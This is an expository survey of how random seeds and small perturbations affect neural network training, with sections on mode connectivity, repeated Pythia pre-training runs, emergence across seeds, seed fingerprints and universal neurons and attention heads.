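The networks were about 90% accurate, so the disagreement of nearly 11% is close to what calibration predicts. In the example Summers and Dinneen followed in detail, the altered network's accuracy differed from the original's by 0.18 points after one epoch, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. By the end of training, their accuracies were nearly equal, at 90.12% and 90.0%. The tiny change had hardly affected the number of images the network got wrong, but it had changed which ones.

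Changing one bit in a linear model did not change any test predictions. Adding a single hidden layer was enough to produce the instability. It also appeared in a small language model, where the standard deviation in perplexity was 0.19 after one-bit changes and 0.18 when everything varied. The effect was weaker on MNIST, an easy dataset of handwritten digits, where two runs disagreed on 0.30% of images after a one-bit change and 0.56% when everything varied.

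Jordan repeated the test with one weight multiplied by 1.001. After 128 epochs the altered and unaltered networks disagreed on 5.14% of images, against 5.19% for networks with different seeds. In short training runs the one-weight change had less effect than a new seed, so the instability takes time to have its full effect. This explains why the effects of separate sources of randomness don't add together. Each source disturbs the weights slightly, and training amplifies the disturbance to about the same size.

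### Training two copies from a shared point

Disagreement on test images does not show whether two runs have found related solutions or unrelated ones. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, introduced a test of this that works as follows:

1. Train a network for k steps and make two copies of it.
2. Finish training both copies, with a different data order and different augmentation for each, to get the weights W₁ and W₂.
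3. Build a series of networks with the weights αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂, for 30 values of α between 0 and 1.
4. Find the highest error along this line and subtract the average error of the two trained copies.

This calculation gives the error barrier, and the same calculation with loss gives the loss barrier. Frankle and colleagues count two networks as linearly connected if the error barrier is below two percentage points. They averaged over three starting points and three pairs of data orders for each.

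When the copies separated at the very start of training (k = 0), only a small network for MNIST passed. For all the others, error in the middle of the line rose to the level of random guessing, although both ends were accurate. But the copies soon became connected as k increased:

| Network | Data | Point after which copies stay connected |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% of training |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
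| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

Copies that separate later also have less time to drift apart, which could produce the same pattern. To rule this out, Frankle and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 copies a full-length training schedule after the split, and the barriers hardly changed. The thresholds in the table use error on test images. When error was measured on the training images instead, ResNet-50 became stable somewhat later, and Inception-v3 never did within the range tested.

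The barrier also predicts whether pruning works. One way to shrink a network is to train it, delete the smallest weights, reset the others to their values from earlier in training, and train again. Frankle and colleagues found that a heavily pruned network regained full accuracy only if two copies of it, trained with different data orders, ended up linearly connected. When they reset the weights to their initial values, a pruned ResNet-20 trained with the standard learning rate was 3.2 points less accurate than the full network. Resetting the weights to their values from slightly later in training removed this gap. According to *Model Merging* (2026), an overview, connected solutions from one starting point also share the same small trainable subnetwork.

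In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested how small a disturbance can make two copies of a network diverge at different points in training. They removed all other randomness, including differences in image order and augmentation, and altered one copy once at a chosen moment. For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, altering a single weight at the start reliably produced a loss barrier between the copies by the end of training. The same disturbances applied 0.5% of the way through training produced much smaller barriers. Halfway through, only very large disturbances, around 10% of the scale of the initial weights, had any effect.

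Making the network wider and shallower made it more stable, and so did raising the learning rate more slowly at the start of training. Even with both changes, disturbing the network at initialisation still led to a barrier between the copies. Neither this barrier nor the distance between the copies' weights grew exponentially, although Kwok and colleagues had expected the gap between copies to grow that way, as it would in a standard chaotic system. Networks that start from pre-trained weights are generally far more stable, although fine-tuned language models are a partial exception.

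Chance still matters after the first few per cent of training. Summers and Dinneen also trained networks identically at first and introduced randomness later. Accuracy varied nearly as much when the randomness began after 50 of the 500 epochs as when it was there from the start, and the spread declined only gradually as the randomness began later. Early training settles the region in which a run will end, but later randomness still affects single predictions, because two networks can lie in the same low-loss region, with no barrier between them, and give different answers on individual images. Kwok and colleagues saw a sign of this in their own data, where copies connected in this way still had measurably different internal representations.

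### Lining up the units

Two networks can have a barrier between them and still compute the same function, because reordering hidden units doesn't change a network's output. Suppose a network has two hidden units and outputs max(0, w₁x) + max(0, w₂x). With weights (1, −1) it computes the absolute value of x, with the first unit handling positive inputs and the second negative ones. With weights (−1, 1) the units exchange roles and the output is the same. But averaging the two sets of weights gives (0, 0), and a network with those weights outputs zero for every input. Swapping the second network's units before averaging makes the two networks identical and removes the barrier.

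Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, developed three algorithms that search for such a reordering in real networks. By reordering the units of one network to match the other, they found a zero-barrier connection between two ResNets trained independently on CIFAR-10. They argue that, once reordering is allowed, the low-loss solutions often form nearly a single region. If so, much of the difference between the weights of two runs is only in the order of the units. The results depended on the width of the networks and the length of training, and the paper gives a counterexample showing that the solutions do not always form a single region.

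Later work has narrowed the claim further. *Git Re-Basin* includes a procedure for merging more than two networks, which repeatedly aligns one network to the average of the others. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) argues that this average is a poor target because averaging networks whose units do not yet match may produce a network that performs badly. The paper instead merges networks in pairs, then merges the results in pairs, which takes more computation.

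Kwok and colleagues found evidence against relabelling as a general explanation. They applied the alignment method to their disturbed copies, and it did not lower the barriers at all. The copies had started from the same weights apart from the disturbance, so training had apparently led them to different functions. Kwok and colleagues acknowledge that an alignment method using more computation might still find a match, but they think this unlikely because the method they used does reduce barriers between networks with different starting weights.

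### What a trained network retains from earlier

The experiments above vary the starting point by chance or by tiny amounts. Other researchers have made large, deliberate changes to it and looked for their effects in the trained models. Das and colleagues multiplied the random initial weights by 25 different factors, from 0.1 to 2.5, and trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 from each. They measured memory of the initial scale as the gap in test accuracy between the best and worst factors, after averaging over ten seeds.

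A ResNet-9 trained with plain SGD, a low learning rate and batches of 128 images fitted at least 99.5% of its training images at every initialization scale, but its test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. Extending the training from 300 to 5,000 epochs left this 26.4-point gap essentially unchanged, so fitting the training data does not by itself remove the effect of the initialization. Adam reduced the gap to 4.3 points under the same conditions, and SGD with a learning rate ten times higher and strong weight decay reduced it to 0.3. A well-tuned standard recipe had no measurable gap and the highest accuracy in the study, 94.2%.

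This is compatible with the butterfly-effect study, in which Adam and weight decay made training more sensitive to small disturbances. Even when the scale of the initial weights stops mattering, different seeds can still produce different networks. Jordan's recipe used the same momentum and weight decay as the standard recipe of Das and colleagues, yet networks from different runs classified about 5% of images differently.

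The order of learning can have a longer-lasting effect. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of small convolutional networks on MNIST from identical initial weights. One network in each pair learned the digits 0–4 for ten epochs and then 5–9, and the other learned them in the reverse order. Both then trained on the same mixture of all ten digits, in the same sequence. Because the experimenter set the order, the two training procedures differed, and the experiment tests path dependence more directly than run-to-run variance.

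Within 10,000 updates, 16 of the 20 pairs came to match, meaning that both networks reached at least 97% accuracy and were within 0.2 points of each other. The matched networks still disagreed on 3.06% of test images. Mutlu also compared their internal activations using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score that equals 1 when two sets of activations have the same structure. The matched pairs had a CKA of 0.861, averaged over two layers. In another experiment, with five pairs, CKA was 0.847 after 10,000 shared updates and 0.810 after 50,000. The networks showed no sign of becoming more similar with further training, though five pairs are too few to establish that they become less similar.

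The result held in another five pairs, where both phases used all ten digits and one phase showed them rotated by 90 degrees. The shortfall at the matched points was 0.162. The two histories also produced about equally useful representations. When Mutlu trained new linear classifiers on them with 500 labelled images per digit, the accuracies for the two histories were within 0.1 points of each other on average.

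Mutlu's small, single-author study does not report pairs of networks with the same task order and different seeds, so it is unclear how much of the difference in representations comes from the order of learning. After 10,000 shared updates, the networks had error rates of about 1.4% and 1.5%, so they could disagree on at most 2.9% of images. They disagreed on 2.74%, which means that their errors hardly overlapped. In the MNIST experiment by Summers and Dinneen, by contrast, runs with different seeds had error rates near 0.9% and disagreed on only 0.56%. The networks and training recipes differ, but the comparison suggests that task order affected the networks more than a change of seed would. Mutlu also used no weight decay, which is one of the main things that might have erased the effects of earlier training.

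Initial weights can substitute for some of the effects of architecture. In *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias in Neural Networks*, Bencomo and colleagues (2025) applied meta-learning to 430 models, covering four common architectures and three kinds of task. In meta-learning, an outer round of training adjusts the starting weights until a network learns new tasks of a given kind well. Suitable starting weights greatly reduced the differences in performance between architectures, and sometimes removed them. All the architectures still did poorly on problems far from those in the outer training. These starting weights were deliberately optimised, so the result is weak evidence of how much two ordinary random draws differ. It does show that the distribution of initial weights, which is part of the training procedure, can strongly affect a network's inductive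 bias.

### Equal test scores and unequal stress tests

Jordan's finding that runs hardly differ in true accuracy seems to conflict with an influential paper, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). In it, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, varying only the random seed. The standard deviation of the networks' accuracy was about 0.1 percentage points on ordinary test images. The paper also reports stress tests, which are sets of inputs that probe a specific weakness. On pixelated versions of the images, the standard deviation was about 2.4 points.

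"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" compares medical imaging networks trained with different random seeds. Networks that detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, had similar scores on ordinary held-out photographs of the retina, but their scores varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. Networks that classify skin conditions also had similar overall scores, but their relative performance on different skin types varied with the seed. Part of the extra variation in such subgroups may be noise, because scores from fewer test images are less precise.

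Jordan's own data show that noise is not the whole explanation. Jordan trained 1,000 ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet and applied the same correction for test-set noise to five sets of images:

| Test images | Standard deviation of true accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2, a new sample meant to match the original | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet, a shifted set | 0.179 |
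| ImageNet-R, a shifted set | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch, a shifted set of sketches | 0.257 |

The runs performed almost identically on images like those in training but differed measurably on the shifted sets. On the sketches, about one pair in every 50 runs should differ by more than one percentage point in true accuracy.

Jordan proves that the variance in true accuracy equals the average covariance between a run's errors on two randomly chosen images. When errors are independent, gains on some images cancel losses on others, so every run ends up with nearly the same accuracy. On shifted images the errors are slightly correlated, so they don't fully cancel. Jordan leaves the cause of this correlation open. One plausible explanation is that runs differ in how much they rely on fine texture, which would make little difference on ordinary photographs but would affect many pixelated images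 at once.

Jordan's results therefore agree with those of D'Amour and colleagues where their measurements overlap. A single run is enough to estimate a training recipe's accuracy on familiar inputs, but the next run may score differently on a stress test. Jordan also found no seeds that were robust in general. Accuracy on sketches explained only 14% of the variance in accuracy on ImageNet-R, even though ImageNet-R also contains many sketch-like images. For every other pair of test sets, the figure was below 1%.

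## Repeated pre-training of language models

Pre-training is the long first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a large body of text. It is too expensive to repeat often. Jordan compared 60,000 runs of an image classifier, but researchers rarely have more than ten full runs of a language model. To get hundreds, they have to use tiny models or retrain only part of a larger one.

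### Ten seeds at five sizes

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) extended Pythia, a family of open language models that originally had one training run per size. It added nine runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters (weights), bringing the total at those sizes to 50. Every run used the same code and settings and trained for 143,000 steps on the Pile, an English text collection of about 300 billion tokens. The seed determined the initial weights and the contents of each batch. Because the software shuffles documents before cutting the text into sequences, the sequences themselves differed between runs, as well as their order.

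The learning curves were very similar across seeds. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests rose mostly after step 1,000. In all sizes except the largest, it fell again between steps 10,000 and 100,000, so this drop also came from the training recipe. Small classifiers trained on the models' internal activations could recover grammatical information, such as parts of speech, at similar points in training in every run.

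Individual answers varied more. Van der Wal and colleagues compared each run's answers with those of one reference run using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On two sets of science questions, kappa was about 0.5 from step 10,000 until the end of training. If each question has four options and models choose them equally often, chance agreement is 25%, so a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs give the same answer to 62.5% of questions. Kappa had been higher, at about 0.7, near step 1,000, when the models were much less accurate. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that this was because all the models started with the same wrong default answers.

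Two of the 50 runs, both of models with 410 million parameters, were clear outliers, with sudden spikes in training loss and unusually low final accuracy. Ten runs at that size are too few to estimate precisely how often this training recipe fails, since the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 3% to 56%.

To see when the outliers went wrong, van der Wal and colleagues fitted a hidden Markov model to statistics of the weights at each checkpoint (a saved copy of the language model). A hidden Markov model divides a series of measurements into a few recurring states. Normal runs passed through the states in order. The two outliers entered one state too early, never made the usual transition to the next, and later fell back to an earlier state. These deviations began long before test scores dropped.

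The sequence of states doesn't yet provide an early warning of failed runs. It accounted for 99% of the variance in final scores among the 410-million-parameter runs, but that fit used only ten runs, with two extreme values. At 160 million parameters, where no run failed, it accounted for only 3%. Reliable predictions for the 410-million-parameter runs needed data from at least the first 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

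The collection stops at 410 million parameters because of the cost. Van der Wal and colleagues mention another group that trained a 7-billion-parameter model from ten different seeds but had not released the checkpoints.

### Agreement on the next token

Multiple-choice answers record only a model's top choice. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full probabilities that different runs give to the next token. For two runs with probabilities p and q in the same context, they calculated the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

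KL(p, q) = Σ p(token) × log[p(token) / q(token)]

The sum covers every token in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero if the two runs give identical probabilities, and it grows as the probabilities differ more. For example, if only two tokens are possible, and one run gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while the other gives 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23, even though both runs give the first token the higher probability. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged the divergence over pairs of runs and over contexts from 4,662 tokens of held-out text. They used five of the ten Pythia seeds at each size.

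The runs converged and diverged in four phases:

| Training steps | Difference between runs | What the models were learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Hardly changes | Very little; all tokens remain almost equally likely |
| 16 to 256 | Falls sharply | How common each token is |
| 256 to 2,000 | Rises sharply | How to use the preceding text |
| 2,000 to the end | Falls slowly in larger models | How to use the preceding text better |

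The models' predictions improved throughout training, so it is surprising that they diverged in the third phase. At step 256, all the runs make roughly the same mistake of predicting common words whatever the context. When they begin to use context, each run corrects different parts of that mistake first, so their predictions become less alike even as they all get closer to the true distribution of text.

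In the fourth phase, larger models reconverged faster. The smallest ones hardly reconverged and finished about as far apart as they had been before training. These results may understate the agreement among the largest models, because the five seeds at 410 million parameters include one of the two outliers.

Fehlauer and colleagues note that reconvergence begins at about when models form induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. They suggest that these heads may stabilise training. But the learning rate also stops rising at around step 2,000 and then declines, which could reduce the differences between runs. This decline can't be the whole explanation, since the learning rate fell for the small models too.

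Convergence also depended on the kind of word. Runs agreed well on frequent tokens, on function words such as "the", "she" and "must", and on tokens that the finished model predicted very easily. They agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they ended further apart than they had started. The average divergence is therefore a poor guide to whether two runs agree on an unusual name or technical term.

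Fehlauer and colleagues found a broadly similar pattern when they measured how confidently the models preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. The repeated BERT runs of Sellam and colleagues also diverged and then slowly reconverged, but they have no checkpoints between the start and step 20,000, so they can't show the first two phases.

### Benchmark scores in larger models

Training runs with similar learning curves can still produce differences that matter when researchers compare models. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, a common scale in academic research. Changing the seed changed scores by up to 4 percentage points on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, and by up to 3 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Scores varied by up to 9 points on FDA and 8 on SWDE, which both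 require retrieving information from a document. The variation was similar when Allen-Zhu kept the order of the data fixed and changed only the initial weights.

Allen-Zhu warns that a 2-point gain at the 1.3-billion-parameter scale often comes from the random seed rather than a better architecture. He therefore compares architectures on synthetic tasks that each isolate a single skill. Some abilities were too weak to compare. On questions requiring two linked deductions, every model of this size scored between 30% and 36%, about what guessing would give.

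Part of the variation on ordinary benchmarks is probably test-set noise. If Jordan's calibration argument holds for language models, the scores of runs with a 40% error rate on 1,000 yes-or-no questions would have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points even if the runs were equally good. Two such runs would typically differ by about 2 points. A gap of 8 or 9 points would be hard to explain with noise of this size.

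Averaging over several benchmarks gives much steadier results. In *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues tested whether a short warm-up on artificial data improves a language model. The model trained for 500 steps on strings of interleaved brackets, then on 21 billion tokens of ordinary data. They ran their main 3-billion-parameter comparison with three seeds, each changing both the initial weights and the order of the data, and averaged the scores over ten benchmarks and over checkpoints from the second half of training.

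| Seed | Benchmark average without warm-up | Change with warm-up | Grammar score without warm-up | Change with warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.3 | +1.9 | 79.7 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 54.0 | +1.9 | 80.2 | +0.1 |
| 3 | 54.5 | +1.7 | 81.3 | +0.9 |

The three runs without the warm-up differed by 0.5 points on average, and the warm-up improved all of them by nearly the same amount. Scores on individual benchmarks varied more. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, the three runs scored 32.0, 33.4 and 34.0.

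The grammar scores come from BLiMP, a test of whether a model gives a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair. The effect of bracket training on BLiMP changed sign between seeds, and the largest change was smaller than the 1.6-point range among the models without a warm-up, although earlier researchers had argued that bracket training helps because it teaches a structure similar to grammar. The changes varied more within parts of the test. On sentences with quantifiers, such as "every" or "at least", they were −8.7, +3.9 and −0.3 points.

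Scores also fluctuate during a single run. For one 500-million-parameter model, the warm-up seemed to raise the BLiMP score by 2.9 points at the final checkpoint, but the average effect over the second half of training was −0.3 points. A difference between two final checkpoints can therefore be a temporary fluctuation rather than a lasting effect. Three seeds are enough to show that the grammar effect is unreliable in this set-up, but too few to rule out a small average benefit.

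### Abilities that only some runs acquire

Most runs scored close to the average on the benchmarks above, but other abilities are present in some runs and absent in others. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* reports experiments with small transformers on addition, with 200 seeds at each model size, and on counting, with 250. The researchers trained the addition models on numbers with up to 35 digits and then tested them on 40-digit numbers. To make this feasible, they gave the models markers for digit positions and had them write the digits of the answer in reverse order.

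At many model sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one that could handle the longer sums and one that mostly failed. Single-layer models were perfect on familiar lengths but never managed the longer sums, however wide they were. When the researchers increased depth, a successful cluster appeared suddenly at three layers, and when they increased width, one appeared at two attention heads per layer. The seed therefore helped determine whether a given run succeeded, but only where the training recipe made success possible.

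This bears on a dispute about emergence, the sudden appearance of an ability as models grow. Scaling laws, which forecast performance from model size and training data, usually rest on one run per size. If runs fall into two clusters, such a curve can jump even when the chance of success rises gradually. Suppose successful runs score 90% and failed ones 5%, and the chance of success rises evenly with size:

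| Model size | Chance of success | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20% | 22% | 5% |
| Medium | 40% | 39% | 5% |
| Large | 60% | 56% | 90% |
| Very large | 80% | 73% | 90% |

The average rises steadily, but the most common score jumps from 5% to 90%. Someone who trained one model of each size might see the ability appear at any of the four sizes, or not at all. In this example, about 39% of such sets of four models would include a larger model that fails although a smaller one succeeds.

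The addition models largely followed this pattern. The most common accuracy jumped at a certain size, while the share of runs above 20% accuracy and the average accuracy of those runs mostly rose gradually. The main exception was the step from two layers to three, where success first became possible. On the counting task, average accuracy fell over some ranges of model size because larger models succeeded less often, but the average accuracy of successful runs did not fall.

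The researchers also found that when they followed one seed number across model sizes, some seeds gave smooth curves and others gave abrupt ones. The same seed produces unrelated initial weights in models of different sizes, so each curve is effectively a series of independent draws, and a smooth curve doesn't show that its seed tends to produce smooth curves.

### Are the two clusters only an effect of scoring?

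Critics of emergence have argued that strict scoring can create apparent jumps. If a 40-digit answer counts as correct only when every digit is right, and errors on different digits are independent, raising the accuracy per digit from 95% to 99% raises the chance of a fully correct answer from about 13% to 67%.

To test this explanation, the researchers replaced right-or-wrong scoring with a measure that changes smoothly as the model's probabilities change. For each sum, they took the loss on the token the model predicted worst, and they averaged this over all the sums. Like right-or-wrong scoring, this measure depends on the weakest part of an answer. The runs still formed clusters at sizes where accuracy had two clusters, so right-or-wrong scoring doesn't explain the clusters.

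### Relearning an ability in Qwen2.5

Training a large language model from scratch hundreds of times would cost too much, so the researchers instead started with Qwen2.5, a family of pre-trained models from Alibaba, and replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random values. They then trained the whole model further on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. They did this 80 times for each mixture, with new random values each time.

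For the model with 500 million parameters, the outcome depended on the share of MMLU questions in the training mixture:

- With 5% MMLU questions, most runs scored close to 0%, because they did not answer in the multiple-choice format.
- With 10%, some runs stayed near 0%, while others reached at least 25%, the level expected from guessing among four options.
- With more than 20%, all 80 runs scored around or above 25%.

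When MMLU questions made up 10% of the training data, every run of a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored roughly at chance or better. Its runs split into two clusters only when the share was smaller. Again, the clusters remained under a continuous measure. For the 500-million-parameter model trained with 10% MMLU questions, the distribution of loss on the MMLU test across seeds had more than one peak, and a statistical test rejected a single peak (p < 0.001). The distribution of ordinary training loss had only one peak.

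The runs split mainly by whether they relearned the answer format. Random guessing in the right format would score 25%, so a score near 0% doesn't mean that a model knows less than a random guesser. Only runs that score above 25% show signs of having recovered some of the knowledge the test is meant to measure.

Partial reinitialisation also can't show how often full pre-training would produce such a split. All 80 runs inherited the same lower layers, already trained on a huge amount of text, so the experiment leaves out differences that arise early in pre-training. Those differences could be important, because Frankle and colleagues found that image classifiers diverge most easily early in training. On the other hand, the researchers damaged the model and gave it limited data to recover, which may have created a split that normal pre-training would avoid. The result shows that chance can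 determine whether a partly trained language model relearns a skill, but the proportions apply only to this set-up.

### Attention patterns learned at unpredictable times

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied chance in ordinary pre-training by looking for when each Pythia run acquires a skill, using the same five sizes and ten seeds. One prompt listed the numbers from 1 to 9 and then from 1 to 8. They counted a model as having the skill if its most likely next token was 9.

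Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten runs succeeded at 160 million and at 410 million parameters. At these two sizes, the seed affected when a model acquired the skill but not whether it had the skill by the end of training. Larger models acquired it earlier on average.

In each run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two checkpoints. Baherwani and colleagues suspected that the model had just learned where to direct its attention. An attention head assigns a weight to each earlier position in the text, which determines how much information it takes from there. They tested the idea as follows:

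1. Find the first checkpoint that answers correctly and the one just before it.
2. Give the prompt to the later checkpoint and record the attention pattern of every head.
3. Give the prompt to the earlier checkpoint, replacing one head's pattern with its later version, and measure the change in the probability of the correct answer.
4. Select the 16 heads with the largest effects and replace their patterns together.

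Replacing the patterns recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier checkpoint could already do most of the other processing the task required. In the counting task, some heads had learned to attend to the previous token and others to copy from the earlier sequence, and the model needed both kinds. Three other tasks gave similar results, including one in which the model had to identify which of two people in a sentence was the recipient of an action.

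Baherwani and colleagues chose the 16 heads for their effect on the same prompt, so the test doesn't show that these heads would matter equally on other examples. It identifies what changed just before the skill appeared, but not why this happened earlier in one run than in another.

A simpler experiment offers a partial explanation. Baherwani and colleagues trained small transformers to turn one string of 16 bits into another. Each output bit depended on whether the sum of three particular input bits was odd or even, so the model had to learn which three positions to attend to for each one. The loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped each time the model learned the positions for another output bit. Models trained with different seeds learned the output bits in different orders and at different times. When they biased the attention heads towards the correct positions, learning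 became smooth and almost immediate.

This suggests that chance mainly affects the search for the right positions. There are 560 ways to choose three positions out of 16, and the model gets little useful feedback until it has found most of the right combination. The number of combinations is largest when about half the positions matter, which may be why patterns that depend on an intermediate number of positions were the hardest to learn. The models never learned such patterns in 32-bit strings.

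The regular learning curves in PolyPythias do not necessarily contradict these findings. A benchmark average combines thousands of questions that each run may learn to answer at different times, so its curve can be smooth and repeatable even if each skill appears suddenly. Van der Wal and colleagues also cite evidence that induction heads and other general components form at a similar stage in Pythia models of all sizes.

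### Runs that settle on different rules of grammar

In the tasks above, failing runs lacked an ability. Two runs can also learn different rules that both fit the training data. Linguists often study this with English questions. An English speaker turns "The dog that can swim will bark" into a question by moving the main auxiliary verb, which gives "Will the dog that can swim bark?" A model that learned to move the first auxiliary instead would produce "Can the dog that swim will bark?" In simple sentences with only one auxiliary, both rules produce the same question.

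*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* builds on the set-up of *Sometimes I am a Tree*, by Qin and colleagues, with 80 seeds per configuration and 600,000 training steps. The question examples in the training data always fitted both a hierarchical rule (move the main auxiliary) and a linear rule (move the first auxiliary). Among the other sentences, those with a clause in the middle provided indirect evidence for the hierarchical rule, and those with clauses added at the end provided it for the linear rule.

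On test sentences where the rules gave different answers, a model that always used the hierarchical rule would score 100%, and one that always used the linear rule would score 0%. When 10% of the indirect evidence favoured the hierarchical rule, each run scored either near 0% or between 80% and 100%. A larger share made runs more likely to learn the hierarchical rule, but some still learned the linear rule when all the indirect evidence favoured the hierarchical one.

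In this experiment, larger models were individually more consistent but differed more from run to run. With 90% hierarchical evidence, most three-layer models scored around 70%, so they applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The reconvergence that Fehlauer and colleagues found in larger models therefore doesn't guarantee agreement on every rule. Their measure averages over ordinary text, where sentences that distinguish two such rules may be rare.

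Some runs in Qin and colleagues' experiments kept oscillating, which also complicates the idea that each run settles on one rule. If a run changes its behaviour late in training, its cluster depends on when training stops. A count of final models then gives the chance of each outcome at that stopping point, and longer training could give different proportions.

### Traces of the initial weights

A seed may leave detectable traces in a model even when it has no obvious effect on what the model can do. Before training, a language model gives all tokens almost the same probability, with small random deviations. Fehlauer and colleagues point out that these deviations are nearly uncorrelated between models with different initial weights. They can therefore serve as a fingerprint if training doesn't erase them.

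*SeedPrints* (2026) proposes a method for detecting such fingerprints. It gives two models the same random inputs and tests whether their preferences among outputs are more alike than those of unrelated models. A match suggests that both models descend from the same initial weights. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) traces the initial preferences to the architecture. Even with random weights, the layers of a transformer tend to push the internal representations of different inputs in a common direction. This direction depends on the seed and favours some tokens over others.

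A fingerprint can be easy to detect and still have almost no effect on behaviour. Suppose a trained model's token preferences, measured over 50,000 tokens, have a correlation of 0.02 with those of its untrained version. If the tokens were independent, this correlation would be about 4.5 standard errors from zero, which is strong evidence of a common origin. But the initial preferences would explain only 0.04% of the variation in the trained model's preferences.

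Allen-Zhu's experiments show that initial weights can affect benchmark scores when the data order stays the same. This can happen even if the original token preferences don't survive, because training can amplify a tiny initial difference into a large one, as it did with Summers and Dinneen's one-bit changes. A fingerprint match is therefore evidence about a model's origin, but it doesn't show which answers or rules the model will share with others from the same seed.

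## Comparing the insides of models from different runs

Two models can reach the same answers by different steps. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues proposed the universality hypothesis, which holds that similar features and circuits form in many different models. A feature is a direction in a network's activity that represents some property of the input, and a circuit is a group of features that the weights connect into a computation. Olah and colleagues wrote that strong universality would allow a "periodic table of visual features" (quoted in Trott, 2025, *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*). If the hypothesis were mostly false, researchers would have to study a handful of important models one by one.

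The hypothesis combines several claims that researchers can test separately:

- Single neurons in different runs respond to the same inputs.
- The runs represent the same features, though perhaps along different directions.
- Attention heads in different runs attend to the same tokens.
- The runs use the same algorithm.

### Neurons in GPT-2

The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so a comparison has to begin by searching for counterparts. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, did this for five runs of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that other researchers had retrained with different seeds:

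1. Record how strongly every neuron responds to each of 100 million tokens.
2. For each neuron in one model, find its highest correlation with any neuron in another.
3. Repeat the search after randomly mixing the neurons in each layer of the other model.
4. Subtract the second correlation from the first, and average the result over the other four models.

Step 3 provides a baseline, since the best of thousands of candidates will correlate somewhat by chance. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its average best correlation exceeds this baseline by more than 0.5. A neuron with an average best correlation of 0.85 and a baseline of 0.30 would qualify, since the difference is 0.55.

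Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in the medium-sized GPT-2 were universal, or about 1.3%. The share was 4.16% in the small GPT-2 and 1.26% in Pythia's 160-million-parameter model. The universal neurons usually had clear roles. Some responded to a particular letter, one responded when the previous token contained a comma, and another to medical text.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed the small models through training. They compared the models in pairs, so a neuron needed a close match in only one other model to count. The percentage of universal neurons depended much more on the threshold than on the stage of training:

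| Training steps | Threshold of 0.4 | Threshold of 0.5 | Threshold of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

More than 80% of universal neurons were still universal at later checkpoints. Nandan and colleagues also found that setting the outputs of universal neurons to zero changed the model's predictions far more than doing the same to all the other neurons. This result is surprising, because the other neurons make up about 95% of the total, and it needs replication. Universal neurons in the first layer had an especially large effect.

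If a neuron in one run has no counterpart in another, the other run may still represent the same feature. A network can spread one feature over many neurons, and two runs may spread it differently.

### Attention heads

Attention patterns are easier to compare, because they are defined over the same tokens in every model. For *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers in 26 configurations, with 50 runs of each except the two 12-layer configurations, which had five each. For each head, they recorded the attention weight from every token to each earlier token in each of 100 prompts. They then calculated the cosine similarity (1 for identical patterns, 0 for patterns with no overlap) between the head's pattern and that of its best match in the same layer of another run. A head's stability is the average of this score over prompts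 and runs.

Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In one eight-layer model, average stability fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models.

Replacing the Adam optimiser with AdamW, which adds weight decay, made heads more stable in the models with 8 or 12 layers and hardly changed their perplexity. Bali and colleagues link the increase in stability to the size of the weights. In all 18 configurations with at least four layers, layers with larger query weights (which help determine where a head attends) tended to be less stable, although the correlation ranged from −0.03 (almost none) to −0.96.

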